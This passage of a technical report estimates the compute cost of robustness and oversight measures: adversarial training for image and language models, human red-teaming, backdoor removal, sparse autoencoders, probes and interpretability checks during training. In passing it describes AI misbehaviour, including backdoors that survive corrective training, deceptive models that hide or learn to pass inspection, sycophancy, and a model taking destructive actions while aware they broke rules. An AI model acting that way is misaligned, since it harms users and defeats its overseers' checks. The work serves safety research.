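| Ordinary | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| One attack step | 2.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| Seven attack steps | 9.1 | 3.0 | 18.2 | 24.0 |

Seven-step training on two GPUs took about 7.4 times as long as ordinary training on two GPUs. On eight GPUs, it took about 2.4 times as long as that ordinary run and used about ten times as many GPU-hours. A developer with spare chips can therefore avoid most of the slowdown by using more compute.

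Goodwin and colleagues describe adversarial training on eight GPUs as taking roughly twice as long as standard training, but their standard run used only two GPUs. Standard training on the same eight GPUs took 0.7 hours, so adversarial training took 4.3 times as long on equal hardware. On a subset of ImageNet, it took 4.6 times as long.

Even in a like-for-like comparison, the multiplier fell from 7.4 to 4.3, because using four times as many GPUs made seven-step training 3 times faster but ordinary training only 1.7 times faster. A likely reason is that each GPU can attack its own share of the images without exchanging data with the others, while all the GPUs must synchronise to update the parameters. The advantage is limited because the attack steps on any one image must run in order, and Goodwin and colleagues found that splitting a batch more finely saves less and less time.

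### How much compute robustness takes

The multipliers so far compare compute per training step, not the number of steps a robust model needs. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Researchers usually measure it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with compute. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million computer-generated images. In more than 230 runs, which took over 10^22 operations in total, they fitted formulas such as

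L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but E does not. The constants also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

According to the formulas, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same compute, was about one percentage point more robust. With more compute, over 10^21 operations, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model with a robust accuracy of 73.7 per cent, then a record. By their estimate, training the language model Llama 7B took about 4 × 10^22 operations, so training their model to sort tiny pictures into ten classes took more than 2 per cent as much compute.

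Training the record model took roughly 600 times the compute of ordinary training for a network of the same size. Goodwin and colleagues' ordinary classifiers were trained on 7.5 million images, counting repeats, while the record model was trained on 500 million. That is 67 times as many images, and each took 9 times the compute. The record model was also slightly less accurate on clean images than typical ordinary networks.

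This multiplier need not grow with model size. With realistic images, the best use of compute is to increase the size of the model and the dataset at about the same rate, as in compute-optimal training of language models. If a developer scales ordinary and adversarial training this way, the compute for both grows at the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues tested only one family of networks on one dataset, so this may not hold for other networks or datasets.

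The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, about the level people reach on the attacked images. Matching people would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures more than additional compute.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of Bartoldson's team, along with GPT-4, classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record model and judged that 727 no longer matched their original labels. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the model, because the attack had created a clear picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

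Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5 to 96.5 per cent. These figures are rough, because the three people were all authors and the estimate assumes that people would correctly classify every image the model did. Still, the curve that leads to 10^30 operations partly measures the compute needed to give answers that people would consider wrong. Attacks during training can also create images like these, in which case the model trains on wrong labels.

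Adversarial training needs very little human work unless someone has to check the attacked images and remove those whose labels no longer fit.

### Why robust models need more examples

Some of the extra compute goes to processing more training data. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning, even for very simple tasks.

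In one of their models, an image is a list of d numbers. One class follows a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and the other follows the same pattern with the signs flipped. Every number also has random noise proportional to d^(1/4). The noise hides the pattern in any single number, but the evidence from all d numbers adds up, so one labelled example is enough to classify new images well.

The pattern learned from one example is still mostly noise. An attacker can exploit this by shifting every number by a small amount ε in whichever direction pushes the classifier toward the wrong answer, so that d small errors add up to a large one. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, and the attack stops working when n is on the order of ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better.

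A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a typical ImageNet input has 150,528. By this formula, the larger input requires about seven times as many examples for the same ε, while the ordinary learner still needs only one example. Real images are not random patterns, so the theorem doesn't predict actual dataset sizes.

Experiments show that adversarial training needs a lot of data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images in training while holding the number of training steps fixed. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 images had 56.9 per cent accuracy under a 40-step attack. When nine tenths of the images came from a pool of 50 million generated ones, that accuracy rose to 73.8 per cent, and accuracy on clean images rose from 77.2 to 94.4 per cent.

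The 27-pass count leaves out the compute needed to generate images. The best generators that Bartoldson and colleagues used run 18 to 20 steps for each image. If each generator step takes as much compute as one forward pass of the classifier, an image used only once adds about 20 passes to the 27. Reusing the images, or sharing them between laboratories, reduces the generation compute per use.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet since 2024

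Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97 per cent at a 2025 conference, about 1.3 percentage points above the 2024 record. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Training it for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised robust accuracy from 72.2 to 75.0 per cent. At the speed they report, the longer run took about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large part of one of Google's AI supercomputers.

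Switching to a smaller transformer cut the compute for each pass by 44 per cent compared with a 2023 record-holder that had three times as many parameters. With the same number of epochs, the smaller network did slightly better.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 model first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. Another model scores higher on AutoAttack (75.3 per cent), but RobustBench ranks it second because an attack designed for its defence cut its score to 73.1 per cent. Differences of one or two points between leading models may therefore depend on the attack used as much as on the training.

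Thorough testing also takes a lot of compute. An attack on one image can take dozens of forward and backward passes, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the test images to save compute. Tests that use less compute tend to overstate the model's robustness. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that running an attack in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 32-bit made it substantially weaker.

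Scale helped more on ImageNet, where the usual limit on changes is 4 levels of brightness instead of 8. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter model on over a billion images and reached a robust accuracy of 71.0 per cent. The previous best was 59.6 per cent, and the new model took about 12 times as much compute.

To save compute, Wang and colleagues trained in two stages. The long first stage used shrunken images and only one or two attack steps, and the short second stage used full-size images and three attack steps. In a smaller test, taking three attack steps in the first stage instead of one doubled that stage's compute without improving robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

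Their results also fit the theory about data. On the original ImageNet images, a larger model gained only 0.2 percentage points over the next size down, despite taking more than three times the compute. With a dataset ten times as large, it gained 2.2 points.

The table compares how much compute each gain in robust accuracy took. The last column gives the average factor by which compute grew for each additional percentage point.

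| Change | Gain in points | Compute multiplied by | Factor per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' smaller model, 2,000 to 6,000 epochs | 1.2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' larger model, 2,000 to 10,000 epochs | 2.8 | 5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' prediction from 74 to 90% | 16 | 10^9 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, previous best to Wang and colleagues' second-best model | 10.2 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
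| ImageNet, Wang and colleagues' second-best model to their best | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Every factor is above 1, so compute grows exponentially with the robustness target. The factor for the first ImageNet gain is low partly because Wang and colleagues improved both the method and the data. On CIFAR-10, the predicted factor for the remaining improvement is much higher than for most recent gains.

Most researchers work at a much smaller scale. *Generalist++* (2025) describes large-scale adversarial training as still limited by the compute it needs, and its ImageNet experiments used three attack steps instead of ten. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, training a mid-sized robust model on ImageNet took one GPU 10 hours, while the next size up took four GPUs six days, about 58 times as many GPU-hours. Captioning the training images with a language model took another 480 GPU-hours, nearly as many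 as training the larger model.

Making models larger gives some protection without adversarial training, but mainly against crude attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attacks such as random noise and added shapes succeed about 13 percentage points less often for every tenfold increase in parameters. These attacks don't use the model's gradients, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that do.

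Robust models also lose some accuracy on clean images, so it can be impossible to compare how much compute robust and ordinary training need to reach the same performance. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' accuracy on clean images was lower by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

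The largest training runs have narrowed this gap. Wu and colleagues' best model classifies 95.8 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Bunzel gives 96.0 per cent for a widely used ordinary network, and the best ordinary model reaches 99.5 per cent. On clean ImageNet images, Wang and colleagues' best model reaches 83.9 per cent, compared with a median of 82.6 per cent and a maximum of 91.0 per cent for the published ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison.

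## Adversarial training of language models and how its cost grows with model size

Searching for a text that makes a language model fail can take hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as training on that text. Perturbing the model's internal activations instead of its text reduces the compute for a whole training step to about six times that of an ordinary step. In the best measurements so far, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness grows more slowly than pretraining compute as models get larger. But those measurements come from small classifiers facing one family of attacks, and the advantage may shrink as models grow.

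### Why text takes longer to search

An attack on an image model can follow the gradient by making each pixel slightly brighter or darker. Text is made of discrete tokens that can't be adjusted slightly, so the gradient can only help pick replacements that might cause a failure. A text attack then has to run the model on many of these candidates to find the ones that do.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers for tasks such as spam detection and attacked them with a standard search for adversarial text. Each iteration computes one gradient and tests 128 candidates, which takes the equivalent of 2 + 128 = 130 forward passes. A search takes 1,040 passes with 8 iterations and 8,320 with 64, compared with 20 for a ten-step image attack. Training on the resulting text takes only 3 passes. The search can take fewer computations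 if only the end of the text changes, because the program can reuse the model's computations on the beginning.

In each round of training, Howe and colleagues searched for attacks on 200 examples and trained on 1,000. The search takes at least 208,000 passes, while the training takes 3,000, or three per example. The first round alone therefore takes more compute than the ordinary fine-tuning that produced the classifier, which took 180,000 passes (20,000 examples, three times each). To reuse the results of each search, they kept old attacks in a pool, which supplied 800 of the 1,000 training examples in later rounds.

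The full adversarial training schedule takes roughly 30 times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning for the largest models and 300 times for the smallest, which train for more rounds. But it adds well under 1 per cent to the compute used for pretraining.

The search also adds serial work. The program can test the 128 candidates and attack the 200 examples in parallel, but the iterations must run in order, and each round must wait for the model from the previous one. The search runs about 208 sequential iterations over five rounds for the largest models and about 2,200 over 60 rounds for the smallest.

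### People as attackers

A program can run this search only if it can tell when an attack has succeeded. That is easy for a spam filter, provided the added tokens do not turn an ordinary email into spam. For open-ended answers, a person or an automated judge has to evaluate each result.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors then wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed, first by hand and later with a tool that suggested changes. The researchers had also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, without much success.

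Adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a successful attack:

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The contractors wrote 1,745 attacks by hand and 6,417 with the tool for training and validation. At the starting speeds, these would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly seven days for 50 people working six hours a day. This estimate is rough because the pass mark was easier during data collection than in the timed tests, but the classifier also improved along the way. People also labelled the rest of the data, and if each label took 30 seconds, the 166,210 training examples would add about 1,400 hours. Training the four versions of the classifier took 1,200 GPU-hours, including 25 runs per version to choose the settings.

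Human-led attacks take longer as the defence improves. If each campaign of the same size took twice as long as the one before, the fifth would take 16 times as many hours as the first, but a single measured doubling is too little to establish that trend. Doubling the search time is also a modest gain in safety. One researcher, working with the tool for about an hour, still found a text that the classifier did not flag, although a character plainly dies in it.

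The improvement did not show up on ordinary stories. Each of the four versions missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 labelled examples. Measuring such low failure rates by random sampling requires an even larger test set, which adds more human hours.

### Perturbing activations instead of text

Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute. Gradient steps become useful again because activations vary continuously, as pixels do. For each training example, the program searches for a small change to one layer's activations that increases the error, then trains the model to answer correctly despite that change.

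*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin et al., 2026) estimates that an eight-step search for an attack takes about two thirds of the compute in an adversarial training step. If the remaining third covers training on the clean and attacked versions, at three passes each, the whole step takes about 18 passes, six times as many as an ordinary step. That is close to the multiplier for image classifiers.

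Their July 2026 method reduces compute by freezing the model and training only a small correction module at one layer, with at most 0.02 per cent as many parameters as the model. It also runs the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. The table gives the operations per training step, in trillions, and how often a token search still made the trained model misclassify film reviews.

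| Model | Token search: operations | Activations: operations | 2026 method: operations | Token search: attacks that succeed | Activations: attacks that succeed | 2026 method: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3,750 | 167 | 140 | 58% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 331 | 66 | 39 | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 162 | 29 | 20 | 19% | 14% | 33% |

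Perturbing activations took 5 to 22 times fewer operations per step than searching over tokens. It also gave better protection against token attacks, although more rounds of token-based training might have narrowed the gap. The protection against token attacks matters because a change to the activations need not correspond to any text an attacker could write, so resistance to such changes is weak evidence that a model can resist real attacks.

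The new method cut the operations per step by a further 29.6 per cent on average, with a range of 16 to 41 per cent. On the estimate above, that lowers the multiplier from 6 to about 4.2. It also made the models less robust. On Llama, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2 to 15 per cent, so the compute figures are not for equally safe models. There is little room to remove more of the model during the search. The share of attacks on the Pythia model that succeeded was 26 per cent with the full model, 33 per cent with a quarter of the neurons removed and 89 per cent with half removed.

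### Larger models need fewer rounds

The compute multiplier for a single step doesn't depend on model size, whether the search changes text or activations, so any growth with size must come from the number of steps. Howe and colleagues studied this with the Pythia models, whose developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens. They adversarially trained Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and some classifiers from the newer Qwen2.5 family.

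Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Adversarial training improved robustness at every size. On several tasks, it cut the attack success rate (the share of correctly classified examples that the attack turns into errors) from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more compute in total, because each round took more.

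The compute needed for adversarial training also depends on how strong the attacker is. Howe and colleagues found that when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2 per cent success rate by less than doubling the compute for the attack. If the attacker needed 1.5 times as much for each doubling by the defender, the defender would need about 50 times as much to hold off an attacker with ten times the compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if that trend continues.

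Training against one attack protects only partly against others. Models trained on attacks from the token search also resisted a weaker automated attack. Larger models were better than smaller ones at resisting attacks that placed the harmful tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model reliably resisted attacks that placed them at the beginning. If every new kind of attack needs its own rounds of training, the overhead grows with the number of kinds of attack.

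### The exponent for robust classifiers

Canale used the published data from these experiments to estimate the burden exponent, the rate at which the compute needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size. Canale registered the analysis method before looking at the outcomes, so that the results could not influence the choice of method. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10 per cent on the spam task, with accuracy on clean text within two percentage points of its starting value. The data covered eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained twice.

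All 16 runs reached the target. The compute they needed, including the search, grew as N^0.60, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model 100 times larger therefore needs about 16 times as much compute for adversarial training and 100 times as much for pretraining. As a share of pretraining compute, adversarial training fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

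The estimate is fairly stable. Targets of 5 and 20 per cent gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, and three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, though one of those was too uncertain to classify. Leaving out any one model size kept the exponent between 0.55 and 0.66.

Bias from the training schedule is harder to rule out. Howe and colleagues planned 60 rounds for the smallest models and only 5 for the largest, so that each size would use a similar amount of compute, and they strengthened the attack gradually over the planned rounds. Small models therefore spent many rounds training against weak attacks, which may have inflated the compute they needed and lowered the exponent. The four smallest models all followed the same schedule, but the exponent for those alone is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the schedule biased the result.

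Results also depend on the attack used in training. Howe and colleagues had trained a second set of models against a weaker attack that tries random tokens. When Canale applied the same 10 per cent target to these models, no model of any size reached it against the stronger token search, and the lowest attack success rates were 15 to 35 per cent. When training does not prepare a model for an attack, the target may be unreachable with any amount of compute, in which case there is no exponent to estimate.

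### Why small models can understate the growth

An exponent below 1 for small models may not hold for large ones, because a part of the compute that grows quickly with model size can be too small to notice in small models.

Suppose a classifier has to resist two families of attack, one common and one rare. For a model with 7.6 million parameters, adversarial training against the common family takes 0.299 per cent of pretraining compute, and training against the rare one takes 0.001 per cent. With model size N, the compute for the common family grows as N^0.55 and for the rare one as N^1.3. The table compares the resulting shares of pretraining compute with those from a single power law with Canale's exponent of 0.60.

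| Parameters | Common family | Rare family | Total | Single power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 0.2990% | 0.0010% | 0.3000% | 0.3000% |
| 2.6 billion | 0.0216% | 0.0058% | 0.0274% | 0.0291% |
| 100 billion | 0.0042% | 0.0172% | 0.0214% | 0.0068% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0015% | 0.0343% | 0.0358% | 0.0027% |

Across the model sizes in Howe and colleagues' data, the two predictions differ by much less than the scatter between runs. At a trillion parameters, the true share is 13 times the predicted share and is growing. Canale found some upward curvature in the Pythia results, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). A fit on small models can also err in the other direction if some kinds of failure disappear as models grow.

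An exponent above 1 matters little in practice when the share starts this low. In the example, the total is still under 0.04 per cent at a trillion parameters. A stricter target or a stronger attacker could raise the starting share considerably.

### Correcting false answers, risky dispositions and sycophancy

Canale also ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same training recipe at every size. The pilot used ordinary corrective training on fixed sets of examples, without searching for new failures. It covered false answers to factual questions, risky stated dispositions (such as wanting power or resisting correction) and sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed. Each run trained an adapter, extra parameters amounting to less than 2 per cent of the model, until the model met the target.

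| Failure | Rate before training, smallest to largest model | Target | Exponent, all sizes | Exponent, 7 billion parameters and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% → 12% | 10% | −0.05 | 0.63 |
| Risky dispositions | 37–48% across sizes | 5% | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | 61% → 96% | 55% | 0.83–0.89 | 0.93–1.22 |

The exponents describe how compute grows with model size. Since the compute per example is proportional to model size, an exponent of 1 means that every model needs the same number of examples. The exponent for false answers was near zero because larger models needed far fewer examples.

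That advantage exists partly because the largest model started out giving false answers only 12 per cent of the time, so it had little to correct. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09, measured in a comparable way, to 0.57. The exponent for risky dispositions barely changed.

For sycophancy, it is unclear whether compute grows more slowly than model size. The first estimate was 0.89, but it relied on a single run at 72 billion parameters, which needed unusually many examples to reach the target. Two more runs at that size needed a normal number of examples and lowered the estimate to 0.83, which was still too uncertain to classify under the rules Canale had registered.

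The exponents for false answers and risky dispositions were higher among larger models, as in the two-family example. Curves fitted to the same data give exponents at 72 billion parameters of 1.15 for false answers (interval 0.04 to 2.34) and 0.99 for risky dispositions (0.63 to 1.33). These intervals are wide, so the overhead could stop shrinking as a share of pretraining near that size. In a second family, Qwen3, the exponents were again well below 1 across the full range of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but excluding the smallest model raised the exponent for risky dispositions from 0.30 to 0.85.

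The exponents exclude the work of finding failures and testing the models, both of which adversarial training adds. Testing took 45 to 71 per cent of the pilot's GPU time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. All the tests were questions with two possible answers, so a model may have learned something about that format instead of changing its behaviour more generally.

In a separate test, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the behaviour at every model size. When the examples lacked the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 of them in four of the five models.

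## Interpretability checks during training: tools, pauses and restarts

In Canale's backdoor test, the hidden behaviour usually survived thousands of corrective examples that lacked the trigger. An interpretability check might find such a problem without the trigger, because it examines the model's activations rather than its answers. Simple checks add almost no compute, but detailed tools can take a lot to build. The largest overhead may be the training that a developer discards when a model fails a check.

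### When to inspect

The simplest arrangement is a single check between training and deployment. A developer who finds something wrong can discard the model and start again. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", golf slang for a free second shot, following the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. One inspection takes little work, but a failed check wastes the whole training run. Hubinger thought the check could plausibly catch a model that had learned a rough substitute for the intended goal, but probably not one that was hiding its aims.

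Checking a model at intervals wastes less training than checking it only at the end. In Hubinger's version for amplification, a person helped by an earlier copy of the model inspects the model each time the developer updates the copy it learns to imitate. The checks must be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears, because a deceptive model might start to hide it. Training could take more compute than planned if the model never passes a check, for example because training doesn't naturally produce models that the tools can read. The distillation that keeps amplification's compute manageable may also make the model more capable than its inspector.

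Relaxed adversarial training puts the inspector's verdict into the training objective. The developer trains the model to imitate the amplified answers and, at the same time, to lower the inspector's estimate of the probability of catastrophe:

L = L_imitation + λ · P(catastrophe, as the inspector judges it)

Here λ sets how much the verdict counts. Training on the verdict takes more oversight than checking at intervals. Inspecting 1,000 answers at each of ten checkpoints takes 10,000 inspections, while a verdict on each of 300,000 training episodes takes 30 times as many. In return, training pushes the model towards passing, so fewer checks should fail. The model may also learn to pass inspection without being safe. Hubinger therefore thought the comparison with interval checks depends on whether training on the verdict makes models easier or harder to inspect.

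### Building the tools

An activation is a long list of numbers, and a single number in it usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a shallow network that learns to rebuild each list by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Many features match recognisable concepts, such as bugs in code or keeping secrets.

Training sparse autoencoders on a small language model takes little compute. The autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) each trained in under an hour on one GPU. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Collecting the activations is a minor part of the work. If a model is pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, running it forward over 40 billion takes about 0.13 per cent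 as much compute as pretraining.

Training the autoencoder takes more compute as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for full training rose roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. The compute per token is also proportional to n, so the total grows roughly as n^1.65. Going from 16 million features to a billion would take about 900 times as much compute, and going to a trillion about 80 million times as much. These figures are probably too low, since Gao and colleagues point out that the number of tokens must eventually grow faster than n^0.65, or each feature would receive almost no training signal.

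OpenAI suggested that mapping a large model completely could take billions or trillions of features. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The deployed model would keep its original activations, but a check that reads only the reconstruction could miss whatever the autoencoder leaves out.

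Anthropic similarly concluded in 2024, after extracting millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, that finding the full set with the same technique would take far more compute than training the model had. Some of the effort was also wasted, since Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder were ever active. Their changes to the training method cut the share of inactive, or dead, features to 7 per cent.

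Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, and that for larger models the error falls more slowly as the autoencoder grows. This is the best evidence that the overhead of building detailed tools can grow with model size, but it does not show whether that overhead grows faster than pretraining compute.

Training smaller dictionaries for every layer also takes a lot of compute. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum et al. (2024) at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders, with over 2,000 variants, on Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. By their figures, a mid-sized autoencoder with 131,000 features would take about 24 hours to train on eight third-generation TPUs. The whole suite used over 20 per cent as much compute as training GPT-3. That would be enough to train a 9-billion-parameter model on about 1.2 trillion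 tokens, or 15 per cent of its pretraining if it was trained on 8 trillion.

The Gemma Scope team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, because regenerating the data even once would have cost at least ten times as much as storing it for 10 to 100 days. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its suite of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

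The compute needed for tools that follow a computation across layers also grows with the number of layers. In a straightforward design, it rises with the square of that number, because each layer's features help to rebuild the layers after it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) cut this to roughly linear growth by skipping inactive features. It also initialized the multi-layer tools from single-layer ones.

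Checking at intervals also depends on whether a tool built for one checkpoint still works on the next. McDougall and colleagues adapted the autoencoders for their pretrained models to the chat versions instead of training new ones from scratch, and earlier work had found that most features carry over. Suppose a tool takes 2 per cent of the run's compute to build. Building a separate tool for each of ten checks would take 20 per cent, but building one and updating it nine times would take 3.8 per cent if each update takes a tenth as much compute as the first build.

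### Running the tools

A probe is a much simpler tool, usually a single weighted sum that turns an activation into a score for one property, such as harmfulness. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself takes about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001 per cent.

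Copying activations out of the model could also slow it down, but the delay seems to be tiny. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found no measurable delay from copying one layer's activations when the model processed one input at a time, and a 0.067 per cent delay when it processed eight.

Systems that serve the public have used probes to find dangerous requests. Usually a probe reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a separate model:

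| System | Added compute |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku filtering for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 25% |
| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% |
| Probe first, with a separate model for flagged traffic | about 1% |

The first figure comes from a 2025 post by Anthropic, and the other two from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second model. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar saving. Its probes classified cyberattack requests as well as Gemini models did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

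The same arithmetic applies in training, where the model also computes its activations anyway. A large autoencoder adds much more compute, because its first step multiplies each activation by the whole dictionary. For a 9-billion-parameter model with about 3,500 numbers per activation, running an autoencoder on a single layer adds about 5 per cent to the compute of a forward pass if the dictionary has 131,000 features, and about 40 per cent if it has one million. A developer can avoid most of this extra compute by running the autoencoder on only a sample of the training transcripts.

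Collecting examples for a probe can take more compute than fitting or running it. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) covers probes that stop an agent's attempt at a task when it is likely to fail, and gives the number of attempts after which such a probe has paid for itself:

N = C_data / (s·C − C_mon)

C_data is the compute used once to collect examples and fit the probe, C is the average compute per attempt, s is the fraction of C that the probe saves, and C_mon is the compute used to monitor one attempt. If C_data equals the compute for 2,000 attempts, s is 10 per cent and C_mon is 1 per cent of C, the net savings match the initial compute after about 22,000 attempts. Over 300,000 training episodes, the probe would save about 8 per cent of the compute, provided that training could count the stopped attempts as failures and the probe stayed accurate as the model changed.

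Safety probes bring no such saving to offset the data they need. A probe for deception also needs examples of deception, and Hubinger noted that producing them seems to require deceptive models, which the developer is trying to avoid.

### Reviews before release

The most detailed accounts of internal inspection before release come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being evaluated and then audited its behaviour. Running each audit with and without the suppression doubles the compute for those tests, though not for training.

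Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of an online summary of the system card. The autoencoder was far from a complete map of the model, but it was useful. *Section 4a*, another page of that summary, lists internal representations of concealment and strategic manipulation that were active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them.

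Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security took part. A one-day pause adds only 1 per cent to the length of a 100-day training run. But this review controlled access to the model, whereas an interval check in Hubinger's sense would control whether training continues.

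The findings seem to have led to correction and disclosure more often than to restarts. Nearly all of the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic described the final version as greatly improved, though not entirely free of such behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disclosed that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these were transgressions. Anthropic released the models with that finding disclosed. A check that informs a release without stopping anything discards no training, so the system cards don't show how much compute or time restarts would take.

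### Repeating failed training

Suppose a training run has ten equal stages, each with a 0.9 chance of going well. If the developer checks the model after every stage and repeats any failed stage from the last good copy, each stage takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the run takes about 1.11 times the compute of one without failures.

If the developer checks only at the end, all ten stages have to go well in the same run. The chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the developer needs 2.87 full runs on average. With twenty stages, checking each one still multiplies the compute by 1.11, but a single check at the end multiplies it by 8.2. If longer runs have more stages with the same risk per stage, the overhead factor stays constant with a check at every stage but grows with a single check at the end.

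If a model fails the final check, a developer who saved copies during training can inspect them, find the last good one and continue from there. This reduces the average from 2.87 runs to 1.61, provided that the tools work on the older copies.

Checking more often reduces the amount of training discarded but adds pauses. The table shows a 100-day run divided into different numbers of stages, with a one-day pause for each review and a constant 35 per cent chance that the whole run has no failures.

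| Checks in a clean run | Compute multiplier | Average days, including pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.87 | 290 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 173 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 130 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 122 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 126 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 153 |

A review can't start until training reaches the stage it checks, so extra machines can't shorten the pauses. But the developer can keep training during each review and discard a day's work if the check fails. With ten checks, this cuts the average length of the run from 122 days to 113.

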